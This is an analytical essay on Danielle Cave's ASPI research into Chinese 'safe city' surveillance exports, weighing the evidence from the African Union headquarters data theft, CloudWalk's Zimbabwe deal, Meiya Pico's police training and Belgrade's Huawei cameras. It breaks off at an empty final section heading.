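# Danielle Cave on Chinese "safe city" surveillance exports

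## Danielle Cave's research and the systems it tracks

Danielle Cave is an Australian security researcher who studies the overseas business of Chinese technology companies. In 2019 she was deputy director of the International Cyber Policy Centre at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, and helped lead its project to map where those companies operate and what they sell. Their products include "safe city" systems, which combine cameras, analysis software and a police command centre, and which city and national governments acquire for public security. Cave and her co-authors argue that these systems carry risks beyond those of ordinary surveillance equipment because of the political system in which the sellers developed.

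Cave did most of this work with others. She and Hoffman set out the argument in *Mapping China's technology giants* in April 2019, with Alex Joske, Fergus Ryan and Elise Thomas. That November, *Mapping more of China's tech giants*, by Cave, Ryan and Xu, extended the argument to companies that specialise in artificial intelligence and surveillance. Cave had written alone on a related subject in July 2018, the headquarters that China built for the African Union in Addis Ababa. That article, *The African Union headquarters hack and Australia's 5G network*, appeared on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist.

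Danielle Cave was previously a research associate at the Lowy Institute and undertook doctoral study at the Australian National University, according to the institute's *Danielle Cave* page. By April 2025 she was ASPI's Director of Executive, Strategy and Research, according to the programme of a Canberra conference, UNSW Canberra's *The Athena Series* (2025). She published her argument about safe cities in 2019. ASPI returned to Chinese surveillance technology in December 2025 with *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). *The party's AI* examined how China's new AI systems affect human rights, and Cave is not among its eight authors.

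### What a safe city contains

"Safe city" is a marketing term. In *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, Gagliardone (2020) points out that Huawei, the largest supplier, uses it for its policing products, while its Chinese competitor ZTE sells "smart city" projects. A safe city is the part of a smart city that serves the police, while the broader term covers any use of sensors and data to run city services, including traffic and energy.

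Cameras in streets and public buildings send video over a network to analysis software. A facial recognition program compares each face with stored images, and a number-plate reader converts each plate to text and looks it up. A central platform, described by the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), combines the cameras' output with criminal records and other government databases. It supports one or more command centres, where staff watch the results and direct the response. Huawei also offers crowd monitoring, detection of abandoned objects and social media monitoring, according to *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019) by Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

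Integration matters more than the cameras. A camera by itself only records a street, but once it feeds a platform that also holds identity records, the police can identify a passer-by and trace that person from one camera to the next. Greitens therefore does not count cities that have only bought Chinese cameras. She also notes that several companies often supply one system, with one providing the core platform and others adding parts, and that some cities reportedly combine Chinese and Western technology. A "Chinese safe city" may thus be only partly Chinese, and nobody has systematic data on which company supplies which layer.

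Vendors often sell the package ready to run and at a competitive price, according to the Perth USAsia Centre's *Surveillance for sale*. Some contracts also include technical consulting. Cave and colleagues observed in November 2019 that loans from the state-owned Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank) frequently pay for the surveillance technology these companies install abroad.

Greitens describes a deal from Xi Jinping's state visit to the Philippines in November 2018. The Philippine interior department agreed to work with Huawei and a Chinese construction company on a system of 12,000 cameras, with a command centre linking the police, the fire and prison agencies and the emergency telephone line. The system was meant to cut crime by 15% and improve response time by 25%. China Eximbank was to lend 19.11 billion pesos, or 94% of the planned cost of 20.31 billion (close to US$400 million),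 so the Philippines would borrow from the Chinese state to pay Chinese companies. In April 2026, Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* described governments in Nairobi, Lusaka and Abuja also using Chinese credit lines together with Chinese surveillance technology.

### The party-state thesis

In the introduction to their April 2019 report, Cave and her co-authors call the companies highly competitive and innovative, and acknowledge that they did much to put modern technology within reach of hundreds of millions of people, especially in developing countries. But they argue that the companies' close relationship with the Chinese Communist Party makes their expansion "about more than commerce".

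When ASPI's team relaunched the project in June 2021, it restated the thesis in The Strategist's *Mapping China's Tech Giants* (2021). The companies come from a "party-state", a single system made up of the Party and the government it directs. The team argues that this environment "shapes, limits and drives" what the companies do abroad and sets them apart from other large technology companies.

Of the three verbs, "drives" is the hardest to justify. To show that the party-state shapes and limits a company, one need only show that Beijing sets the conditions in which the company works. There is good evidence of that, including the state bank's loans and the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A companion report of 2021 added the example of Chinese regulators tightening control over technology firms that had grown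 for a decade under fairly light oversight. That campaign shows that the Party can discipline these firms, but also that they had been growing in ways it wanted to curb. Showing that the party-state drives a company would take evidence that Beijing wanted that company in a given city, and a contract does not show whose idea it was.

ASPI mapped only Chinese companies, so the thesis's contrast between them and American or European suppliers cannot be tested with its data. The contrast is based on what the researchers know of China's institutions.

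In the November report, Cave and her colleagues also write that most of the companies are selling techniques abroad that have long been used on Chinese citizens, especially in Xinjiang. They justify the project partly by arguing that Chinese firms should face the same scrutiny as Western firms, which journalists and civil society already hold to account for ethically questionable work.

### How ASPI built the China Tech Map

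The evidence is in a public database, the China Tech Map, which ASPI launched in April 2019 as Mapping China's Technology Giants. Researchers compiled it from publicly available material and plotted each company's overseas projects, laboratories, cables and partnerships on a world map. Every data point comes with an explanation and links to more information, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

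The first version covered 12 companies, including the camera manufacturer Hikvision. The World Economic Forum's *Tracing the global rise of China's tech giants* (2019), which drew on ASPI's data, lists Hikvision alongside Huawei, Baidu and Tencent. In November 2019 ASPI added 11 more, bringing the total to 23. These included the camera manufacturers Dahua and Uniview, the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii, YITU and CloudWalk, and BeiDou, which is the Chinese government's satellite navigation system rather than a company. By June 2021 ASPI had added another four, including the security equipment manufacturer Nuctech, for a total of 27.

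The Daily Wire reported in *This Online Tool Lets You See How Chinese Tech Companies Are Influencing the World* that, before the November update, the map held 75 smart-city projects in 46 countries and about 1,700 points of overseas presence. After the update, JD Supra reported more than 2,500 points of presence, including 115 smart-city or public-security projects and 295 "surveillance relationships" in 96 countries. The map relaunched in 2021 with over 3,800 entries, each with up to 15 categories of data.

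These figures partly reflect the expansion of ASPI's own research. Its researchers nearly doubled the list of companies between the first two sets of numbers, so the rise from 75 projects to 115 cannot be taken as growth in the market. Also, not every sale of security equipment is a safe city project. The World Economic Forum's example of Hikvision's presence in the United States was a 2016 sale to a school district in Minneapolis, which is very different from a national police command centre.

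### Why the counts of exports disagree

Other researchers have tried to measure the same trade, and Huawei publishes a figure of its own.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASPI, April 2019, as Greitens reports it | Countries with Chinese surveillance technology | 43 countries |
| CSIS, to September 2019 | Huawei agreements on public security | 73 agreements in 52 countries |
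| Greitens, 2008 to 2019 | Countries with a policing platform from any Chinese supplier | At least 80 countries |
| Huawei, 2018 annual report | Cities that its safe city products "serve" | Over 700 cities in more than 100 countries and regions |

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Hillman and McCalpin looked at one company, but they counted memoranda of understanding as well as signed contracts, and each agreement may cover a whole country or one private commercial development. Greitens included every Chinese supplier but applied a stricter test of what the buyer had to own. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* shows the same pattern in the wider literature, where estimates for 2019 range from 47 countries to more than 100, depending on whether the researcher counts AI surveillance components or smart city technology in general.

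The counts are also not independent, because CSIS lists ASPI's cyber centre among its sources. Agreement between CSIS and ASPI is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

Huawei's figure needs the most caution. It counts cities, so it looks large beside counts of countries or agreements, and the company has a commercial reason to look popular. Greitens expects the true number to fall between Huawei's and those of the think tanks. Huawei's figure is also hard to reconcile with its claim, reported in Privacy International's *Mapping Huawei's Smart Cities creep*, that it has built more than 160 smart cities in over 100 countries and regions. If safe cities are one part of smart cities, there should not be more than four times as many safe cities as smart cities, so Huawei is presumably using the two labels for different product lines or counting them by different rules. In *Digital Sovereignty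 in Postcolonial Africa*, Jili (2025) gives a narrower and more recent figure of sixteen African governments that use Huawei surveillance technology in their everyday operations.

CSIS also sorted its 73 agreements by the buying country's political freedom, using average ratings from the American organisation Freedom House for 2009 to 2018. Countries rated "partly free" accounted for 44% and those rated "not free" for 27%. The combined 71% is the best-known support for the idea that China sells surveillance to governments inclined to misuse it. But 71% of the agreements were also with middle-income countries, and Hillman and McCalpin judged income to be about as strong a predictor as freedom. The percentages also lack a baseline. Showing that Huawei's customers are unusually unfree would require comparing them with all the countries that might have bought, many of which are not free either.

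Even a perfect count of contracts would not show whether the systems work or whether anyone has abused them, which are the two most important questions. Some projects stall. ASPI's 2021 update, as The Strategist summarised it, recorded political, technical and financial setbacks to Huawei projects in Islamabad, Lahore and Punjab. Other projects run but do not deliver what the seller advertised. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the Kenyan regions its systems covered, but the police figures CSIS consulted showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa.

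In a 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Feldstein found AI surveillance systems in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. He concluded that whether a government uses them for repression depends most on the quality of the country's governance. His index covers suppliers of every nationality, so it provides little information about Chinese systems in particular, but it does show why a system's presence on a map is poor evidence of wrongdoing.

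### Who funds ASPI

Critics of ASPI's China research often begin with its funding. The Australian Government owns the institute outright, and the Minister for Defence appoints its council, which includes a nominee of the Leader of the Opposition. ASPI's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) lists a total income of A$14.3 million. Two Department of Defence grants, one for the Canberra office and one for Washington, made up 45% of this. Another 21% came from other federal sources, 10% from overseas governments and 2.8% from defence companies. The US State Department was the largest foreign contributor, with about A$790,000 for three research projects. Cisco Systems, an American network equipment maker that competes with Huawei, paid A$100,000 towards a project on "high-risk" technology vendors in the Asia-Pacific.

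These accounts cover a year long after Cave's two reports and do not show who paid for the reports. The complaint dates back to at least February 2020, when the Labor senator Kim Carr attacked ASPI for taking nearly $450,000 from the State Department to track Chinese research collaborations with Australian universities, a project separate from the map. ASPI put the sum at less than half that, according to Robin (2020) in *The think tank behind Australia's changing view of China*.

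James Laurenceson, an economist at the University of Technology Sydney, makes a broader case against ASPI in *With China-Taiwan tensions ratcheting up, is Australia getting best advice* (2022). He argues that ASPI's charter committed it to giving government a range of alternative views, yet on China it has used public money to lead "the local anti-Beijing charge". He adds that it increasingly relies on foreign governments and industry partners, including weapons manufacturers, many of which have their own interests at stake.

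ASPI answers that having a variety of funders protects its independence, and that it discloses all of them. It added in a 2025 statement to a Senate committee that its analysts write under their own names and that the institute holds no views of its own. The argument about varied funding is only partly persuasive, because foreign money evidently affects how much of this research gets done. ASPI suspended some of its China research when the Trump administration paused State Department grants, as reported in Capital Brief's *ASPI suspends China research as Trump's foreign aid cuts bite*.

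None of these critics identifies a false entry in the China Tech Map, and readers can check entries against their sources regardless of who funded the research. The funding matters more for choices that can't be checked this way, such as the decision to map Chinese companies and leave out their Western competitors.

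## Data security: who can reach what the systems collect

A company that installs a safe city system has access to it during installation, and may keep that access for years afterwards to repair and update the equipment. The system stores faces, number plates and police records. A Chinese company is also subject to Chinese law, wherever its customers are, and the worry is that Beijing could order it to hand over a foreign city's data or to let Chinese intelligence officers in to take it.

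Any of these steps can fail in a particular city. The police may run the system on a closed network that the vendor cannot enter from outside, or hire someone else to maintain it. A company also cannot hand over data it cannot reach, so the legal step depends on the technical one.

### What Chinese law requires

The legal part of the argument is based on China's National Intelligence Law. The passage Cave quoted in July 2018 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep secret whatever they know of that work. A company that had received an order to assist intelligence work could not lawfully admit it, so a company's denial is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

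How Beijing applies the law is much less clear. Matt Schrader quoted the same passage in the Jamestown Foundation's *Huawei's Smart Cities and CCP Influence, At Home and Abroad* (2018) and conceded there are questions about how the law is enforced. He still thought the duty alone should make a Western city hesitate before installing Huawei's hardware. Neither he nor Cave gives an example of Beijing using the law to obtain a foreign customer's data. The passage also leaves open whether the duty extends to records belonging to a foreign police force, and whether "in accordance with the law" sets a real limit.

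### The African Union's servers

Cave's main example is an office network. In July 2018 Australia was debating whether to let Huawei supply its 5G mobile network, and Greg Austin had argued in The Strategist that people calling for a ban had not reviewed all the available information. Cave agreed with him on that one point in her reply, also in The Strategist, and added a fact that the press seemed to have missed.

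The Chinese government built, furnished and paid for the African Union's US$200 million headquarters in Addis Ababa. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that servers there had sent data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m., from January 2012 to January 2017. A later sweep of the building found microphones in desks and walls. The African Union replaced the servers and declined China's offer to configure the new ones. The Financial Times published its own confirmation of the theft within days of Le Monde's report.

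Cave added the name of the main technology supplier, Huawei, which had signed its contract on 4 January 2012, the month the transfers reportedly began. Huawei replaced office computers with "thin clients", simple terminals that rely on central servers to run programs and store files. The company advertised this as a security measure, because thieves would find less to steal on any one desk. But the design also gathered the organisation's confidential documents in a single data centre, where Huawei's website said it had "deployed all computing and storage resources". A safe city's central platform concentrates police data in much the same way.

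Cave found it hard to see how a company with that role could have remained unaware of large transfers every day for five years. If it was unaware, it had missed the theft despite having sold the African Union its data protection, and she regarded that as a national security concern too.

Cave wrote that the case "doesn't mean the company was complicit". She suggested that an insider might have taken the data, or that incompetence might have been the cause. The data might also have come from servers Huawei did not control, although this was less likely because the company claimed to have supplied all the computing and storage. ZTE also had equipment in the conference centre, according to a bidding document, but Cave found little public information about its role.

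China's foreign ministry called Le Monde's report "utterly groundless and ridiculous", and China's ambassador to the African Union used similar words. *African Union headquarters hack (2018)*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, records that African Union officials also dismissed the accusations. Huawei told the BBC that any leak did not originate in its technology, and that the data centre facilities it supplied had no storage or data transfer functions. The claim about storage is hard to reconcile with Huawei's website, which listed storage among the services it provided. Huawei may have meant only the data centre's physical fittings, but its statement does not make this clear.

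The transfers themselves probably happened. Le Monde had several sources inside the organisation, and a former African Union official later told Reuters that its article was accurate. But all of these people are anonymous, and nobody has published a technical account of how the data left the building.

### What the case says about Huawei

New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019) found no public proof that Huawei was complicit or that there was a backdoor, which it defines as a flaw that someone deliberately puts in a system and knows how to exploit. Le Monde had reported backdoors, but without evidence of intent. British evaluators found many security flaws in Huawei's code in 2019, which suggests that Chinese intelligence may instead have exploited careless engineering. Charles Clancy, a former researcher at the US National Security Agency,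 told Congress that the Chinese military could have planted its tools without the vendor's knowledge or cooperation.

The Chinese state also had other means of access, because it had financed and built the African Union's entire new headquarters complex. Whoever hid microphones in the walls did not need Huawei's help. Britain was also interested in the African Union's communications. Documents that Edward Snowden released indicate that its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, spied on them in 2009 and 2010, before the new headquarters opened.

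The other half of Cave's dilemma, that Huawei missed the theft, is weaker than it looks. She shows that Huawei supplied equipment and trained the African Union's technicians, but not that it was responsible for monitoring traffic leaving the network. If the African Union's own staff had that job, they also missed the transfers for five years. Failing to notice the theft would be a good reason to question the competence of a vendor from any country, which matters in choosing a 5G supplier, but it would not be evidence about Huawei's ties to the party-state.

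The National Intelligence Law cannot have been the legal basis for the reported transfers in the African Union case, because it took effect in June 2017, about five months after they ended. Cave also mentions older legislation, including China's counterespionage law, and presents the intelligence law as a separate reason for caution. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that someone in China took the data but poor evidence that Huawei helped, and it bears on safe cities only by analogy.

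### The theft of camera footage in 2020

Hackers later stole surveillance camera footage from the same headquarters. In January 2020 Japan's computer emergency response team warned the African Union about suspicious traffic from its network. Technicians traced it to servers in a basement, where hackers were copying video from cameras in offices, corridors, parking areas and meeting rooms. Reuters' *Suspected Chinese hackers stole camera footage from African Union* (2020) cites an internal memo attributing the theft to a group nicknamed Bronze President. Secureworks, an American security company, confirmed that a web domain involved in the case was linked to the group and told Reuters it had strong evidence that the group operated from China.

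The hackers hid the video in normal network traffic during business hours and paused for lunch. The footage had no sound, and it is unclear whether this theft was connected to the earlier one, according to CCDCOE's *African Union headquarters hack (2020)*. China denied involvement.

This incident is closer to a safe city in one respect, because the thieves wanted camera footage. It is also better supported, by a written memo and two named researchers. But it adds nothing to the case against vendors, because the servers stood in an older building across the road from the Chinese-built conference centre, and Reuters did not name the maker of the cameras. If the account is right, outside hackers reached the video without a supplier's help, and a city that bought its cameras from a Western company could lose footage in the same way.

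Reuters reported that Chinese technicians still helped to run the African Union's digital systems, and that in June 2020 they quickly repaired part of the network after a power failure. The former official expected no formal protest over the stolen footage because the organisation depended on China to keep working. "Attacking the Chinese, for us, it's a very bad idea," he said. An organisation in that position may tolerate a breach that it would otherwise challenge, even if the technicians who maintain its systems had no part in the breach.

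### CloudWalk in Zimbabwe

Cave and colleagues included a case study of CloudWalk, a facial recognition company from Guangzhou, in their joint report of November 2019. Zimbabwe's government was to send images of its citizens to China as part of a deal, so the data would have been shared by agreement rather than stolen.

CloudWalk and Zimbabwe signed a framework agreement in spring 2018. It covered a national face database and facial recognition for financial services and for security at airports, railway stations and bus stations, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*. CloudWalk had a commercial reason to want the face images, because facial recognition software learns from large sets of photographs and tends to make more mistakes with types of faces that are rare in them. A CloudWalk employee told the Global Times, a Chinese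 state newspaper, that the company was "recalibrating the system for darker skin metrics", as quoted in RADII's *China Exports Facial Scan Tech to Zimbabwe*.

The most authoritative description of the data terms in Zimbabwe's agreement with CloudWalk is in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (2021), which announced limits on American investment in CloudWalk and seven other companies. According to the Treasury, the agreement "included a requirement" that Zimbabwe send images from the surveillance network to CloudWalk's offices in China so that the company could improve its software. The Treasury did not publish the agreement or say that Zimbabwe had sent anything. Peter Layton, of the Griffith Asia Institute, likewise wrote that Zimbabwe "will send" facial data on millions of citizens.

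There is much less evidence that Zimbabwe's government delivered the data. In May 2018 CloudWalk was still waiting for a database from the government and training its software on images it had collected itself, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. The article summarised a Global Times interview with Yao Zhiqiang, a director at CloudWalk's research centre. Political uncertainty before Zimbabwe's election had also affected the project.

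Later writers often treat the transfer as a fact. Travers, in *Algorithmic Coloniality?* (2024), relies on press reports and interviews with Zimbabwean experts to conclude that the government handed over huge amounts of biometric data. But Yidi Zheng, in *Capturing the Face* (2026), identifies the key source as a Global Times interview with Yao that has disappeared from the newspaper's site. This appears to be the May 2018 interview, which, if Biometric Update summarised it correctly, described CloudWalk as still waiting for the data. Zheng nevertheless accepts that a transfer took place, and notes that Chinese press reports also mention one. CloudWalk has not disclosed what became of any images it received.

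Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) makes a more specific claim, describing CloudWalk as already harvesting the data of millions of people through biometric voter registration, for processing in China. But Baker's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe*, a study for the non-profit group The Engine Room, names other contractors for that work. Laxton Group, a company based in China, won the contract for the registration kits, and the American company Ipsidy won the contract for removing duplicate voters. The government could still have passed the voter roll to CloudWalk. The headline of Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* (June 2022) says the company had the data, but the article itself describes CloudWalk only as "getting nearer" to a database of registered voters.

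Zimbabwe's deal with CloudWalk may have stalled. Baker, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting from January 2019, writes that Zimbabwe's government realised how valuable the data was to China and demanded better terms, and that Hikvision then made its own offer. "We were just giving away our data," a consultant in the negotiations said. Travers cites a Zimbabwean newspaper article suggesting that the talks with CloudWalk broke down when the government asked for a discount. But Christopher Mutsvangwa, a former presidential adviser, confirmed that Zimbabwe had received facial recognition sensors from the company.

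There is good evidence of the agreement to send images to China. The images plausibly arrived, but this is undocumented. The agreement alone matters for data security, because a firewall cannot protect data that the government chooses to export. In *Zimbabwe Government Is Sending Our Faces To China*, Garikai Dzoma complained in 2018 that the government had not consulted the public about the deal.

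### Access without a hack

Samantha Hoffman, one of Cave's co-authors in April 2019, developed a broader version of the argument with Nathan Attrill in ASPI's June 2021 report, *Supply chains and the global data collection ecosystem*, which Cave did not co-write. They focused on ordinary business, in which most of the 27 companies on the China Tech Map handle vast amounts of personal and organisational data, including data from smart cities, and routinely move it between countries. If Beijing can direct those companies, it can get the data without an attack, which The Strategist's summary of the report described as "simply a matter of turning on the tap". Hoffman and Attrill described how Beijing is building this control through laws, policy documents and state support for setting technical standards.

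This argument does not require a backdoor or a complicit engineer, so the gaps in the African Union case do not weaken it. But it is harder to test, because a routine transfer to a company in China looks the same from outside whether or not an intelligence agency later reads the data. It also applies better to a social media app, which sends data to its maker in normal use, than to a police platform, which can run on the city's own servers without sending the vendor anything.

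Huawei promotes local storage as a selling point. Jili notes that its representatives have publicly offered to help African countries achieve "data sovereignty", meaning control over their own data. The company also builds data centres on the continent. Local storage does reduce the routine flow of data abroad, but it does not determine who can log in to the servers, including those the African Union had in Addis Ababa.

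In February 2023, after an audit found at least 913 devices made by Hikvision and Dahua in Australian government buildings, a Hikvision spokesperson said it was "categorically false" to describe the company as a security threat. The spokesperson said Hikvision cannot access its customers' video and so cannot pass it on. EurAsian Times' *How Dangerous Are China's CCTV Cameras?* reported both this denial and the view of R. S. Panwar, a retired Indian general from the army's signals corps. Panwar thought it wise to presume that a manufacturer can reach all the data whenever a network connects it to the camera, whatever software controls it claims to have. His presumption is a sensible rule for a defence ministry, but it doesn't establish what Hikvision does.

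Some evidence counts against the company's assurance. In 2021 the Italian broadcaster Rai reported that a Hikvision camera on its own premises had sent data to a server in China, apparently because of a glitch. Conor Healy of IPVM, a website that covers the surveillance industry, points out that all cameras have vulnerabilities but that some Chinese models have more. He adds that Chinese law requires companies to report vulnerabilities to the government within two days, which could give the state an opportunity to use them. So even if Hikvision is telling the truth about its own access, Chinese intelligence could still have a way into its cameras.

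A buying country can check part of this itself by monitoring what leaves its network. In 2017 an African Union computer scientist discovered the transfers to Shanghai because he noticed heavy traffic in the middle of the night. But in 2020 the hackers hid their transfers among normal working-hours traffic, and the African Union learned of the theft only because a researcher abroad happened to be examining the hackers' old servers.

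## Effects on governance and civil liberties

A safe city system can harm the people it films even if no data leaves the country, because their own government may misuse the system. Cave, Ryan and Xu discussed this danger in their November 2019 report, which linked the exported techniques to Xinjiang.

People who discuss these exports often conflate three claims: that the systems enable governments to abuse their citizens, that abuse is more likely with a Chinese system than with a similar one from elsewhere, and that Beijing intends the abuse. Proof that a police force misused its Chinese cameras would not show that American cameras would have been less likely to be misused, or that Beijing intended the misuse.

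### The Xinjiang link

Cave and colleagues cited an estimate that China was arbitrarily holding 1.5 million people in detention centres in Xinjiang, most of them Uyghurs or members of other minorities. They added a summary of each company's work in the region to the China Tech Map. They wrote that some of the companies had "actively and repeatedly obscured" that work, including in hearings before foreign parliamentary committees. A buying country that asks a vendor about its record may therefore get a misleading answer.

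Later research has strengthened the domestic half of this argument. *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* (Weber, 2024) collects examples of products built to identify Uyghurs. The report was written for the International Republican Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad. In 2019 Hikvision marketed a camera that could classify a person as Uyghur or Han, China's majority ethnic group. A confidential Huawei document from 2018 recorded that Megvii's facial recognition system had passed a compatibility test with Huawei's equipment. The test included a function that raised an alarm when the system identified a Uyghur. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, Kondi (2026) used government and corporate records, which show what the state itself chose to buy, and found the same surveillance architecture in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong.

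The evidence is weaker outside China. Weber's team found no sign that Chinese companies had sold surveillance technology to other authoritarian governments specifically to identify and repress ethnic minorities. A foreign city may buy from the same companies, and perhaps buy the same cameras, without acquiring the detention centres and checkpoints that made surveillance in Xinjiang so destructive. The Xinjiang record is good evidence of what these vendors are willing to build for a government that asks, but much weaker evidence of what the police in any particular foreign city will do.

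### Meiya Pico and the training of foreign police

Surveillance expertise also spreads abroad. The joint report of November 2019 describes one way this happens in its case study of Meiya Pico, a company from Xiamen in south-eastern China. Meiya Pico specialises in digital forensics, the extraction of evidence from phones and computers. Its best-known product is MFSocket, an app that Chinese police reportedly installed on people's phones during random street checks. According to Chen and Meng, in *What you need to know about Meiya Pico*, the app gives access to photographs, location data, call logs, messages and contacts.

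Meiya Pico worked with China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, on aid projects in Southeast Asia and Central Asia. Cave and colleagues describe these projects as part of the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's programme of overseas investment and infrastructure. The company built forensics laboratories and trained police forces across Asia. A police force could therefore receive both a laboratory and training as a gift, without a tender or loan for a parliament to examine.

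Vietnam's police ministry opened a similar laboratory in Ho Chi Minh City in September 2018 to collect and restore electronic data. According to the ministry's account, *MPS inaugurates hi-tech crime lab funded by Chinese MPS* (Nguyen, 2018), China's Ministry of Public Security paid for it. The article names the Chinese installer as "Li Ya Company", so it doesn't establish that Meiya Pico was involved, but it does confirm from the recipient's side that the Chinese police fund such laboratories.

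The scale of the training is uncertain. Meiya Pico claims to have trained more than 50,000 law enforcement officers, mainly from poorer countries. It also claims that its academy had trained over 110,000 people by 2018, but Weber notes that these included China's own police. A better guide is the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) dataset of all Chinese training for foreign police, which shows that most countries have received some. However, the publicly documented number of trainees is well below what Beijing has promised. The ministry has signed more security agreements in Southeast Asia than in any other region, according to Chestnut Greitens et al.

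Meiya Pico fits the party-state thesis better than most companies on ASPI's map. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in October 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang, and a state-owned enterprise gradually absorbed it, as Turquoise Roof's *A Long Shadow* (2025) recounts. According to The Record's *Chinese firm tied to Uyghur rights abuses now training Tibet police*, it won a contract worth about US$1.32 million in mid-2023 to build two laboratories at the Tibet Police College, one of them for offensive and defensive hacking. When such a company trains foreign police with the Ministry of Public Security's support, there is little doubt that the Chinese state wanted the project, whereas Huawei camera contracts rarely provide such clear evidence.

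What foreign officers learn is much less clear. Ecuadorian police who took a year-long course in Beijing studied ordinary police subjects: drug trafficking, smuggling, terrorism and communications fraud. Others attended an advanced course at Zhejiang Police College that included a visit to Hikvision's headquarters, so at least some of the training also served as sales promotion. Weber points out that surveillance vendors everywhere train their customers. To show that China is exporting methods of repression, researchers would need course materials, or evidence that trainees changed how they treated dissidents after returning home.

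### The study of 11 African countries

*Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, published in March 2026 by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute, is the most extensive recent study of how governments use the equipment. It covers facial recognition and number-plate recognition in public spaces in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Members of the African Digital Rights Network, a group of activists, analysts and academics, wrote the study. Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi edited it and the Open Society Foundation paid for it, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*.

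The 11 governments had spent at least US$2 billion. Nigeria spent the most, over US$470 million, followed by Mauritius with US$456 million and Kenya with US$219 million. Mauritius has about 1.3 million people, so it spent roughly US$350 per person, compared with about US$2 in Nigeria. The true total is certainly higher, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), because the researchers found no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine.

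Nyabiage reported that Chinese companies supplied equipment to all 11 countries, although Israeli, South Korean and American companies also sell in this market. In Semafor's example of the usual arrangement, a US$250 million loan from China Eximbank might require the borrower to buy Hikvision cameras and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE would build and service.

Wakabi said in CIVICUS's *AI*, an interview from April 2026, that the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use the systems' facial recognition to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after a protest has ended. He said the authorities in Mozambique have reportedly put smart cameras in areas where the opposition is strong.

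Some of these findings are firmer than others. Wakabi made a stronger claim about Zimbabwe than the press release that IPS carried, which says only that government critics there fear that the authorities use facial recognition to target them. The Mozambican pattern may have an innocent explanation, because the opposition does well in several large cities, where any police force would want cameras first. The evidence is stronger for Uganda, where separate press reports describe the use of facial recognition against activists.

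The researchers also looked for benefits and found "no compelling evidence" that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. Human rights law allows governments to restrict privacy only when doing so is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and a camera network that does not reduce crime is hard to call necessary. But governments have published little of the data needed to measure the effect, so the finding does not prove that the systems are ineffective.

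None of the 11 countries in the study has a legal framework that can balance security against fundamental rights, according to Wakabi, and almost none has legislation specifically on public cameras, facial recognition or AI. The countries also lack independent oversight, and people misidentified by police have no adequate way to seek redress. The study recommends laws that define permissible uses, limit how long vendors may keep data and require a judge's approval for some kinds of monitoring. These laws would be just as necessary for cameras from countries other than China.

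Wakabi also argues that people who know the police can identify them stay away from protests and censor themselves. This "chilling effect" is plausible, and activists in the countries studied report it, but it is hard to separate from their fear of governments that were arresting protesters before the cameras were installed.

Mauritius shows the same difficulty. Kasenally (2022), in *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius*, describes an "opaque, irregular process" behind the country's safe city project and treats it as a further sign of democratic decline. By her account, democracy was already declining when the government launched the project, so the cameras can't have started the decline, though they may have made it worse since.

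### Belgrade

Serbia's interior ministry agreed with Huawei in 2017 to bring a safe city system to Belgrade. The public learned little about it until early 2019, when the interior minister and the police director announced 1,000 cameras at 800 locations, with facial and number-plate recognition.

The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, asked the ministry for the procurement documents, the camera locations and any assessment of the effects on privacy. The ministry replied that the procurement documents were confidential. Huawei had published an article on its website describing the project and its first test cameras, but the article disappeared after SHARE drew attention to it. Campaigners then started an initiative called Thousands of Cameras, in which residents found and mapped the cameras themselves.

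Serbia's new data protection law, modelled on the European Union's, required the interior ministry to assess the risks of biometric surveillance before starting it. In late 2019 the country's data protection commissioner found the ministry's assessment inadequate. The government then tried to create a legal basis for the surveillance through a new police law, but withdrew the draft in September 2021 after public objections, and withdrew a second version in December 2022. The ministry maintained that it had not switched on facial recognition, but outsiders had no way to check.

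The Belgrade case supports the complaint about secrecy, though it was the Serbian ministry that refused to release the documents. It also suggests how much depends on the buying country's institutions. Campaigners there could appeal to a privacy law and an independent commissioner, and they delayed the most intrusive use of the system for years. They did not get the cameras taken down, so if a future government passed a law permitting that use, the equipment would already be in place.

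### Whether Chinese origin makes abuse likelier

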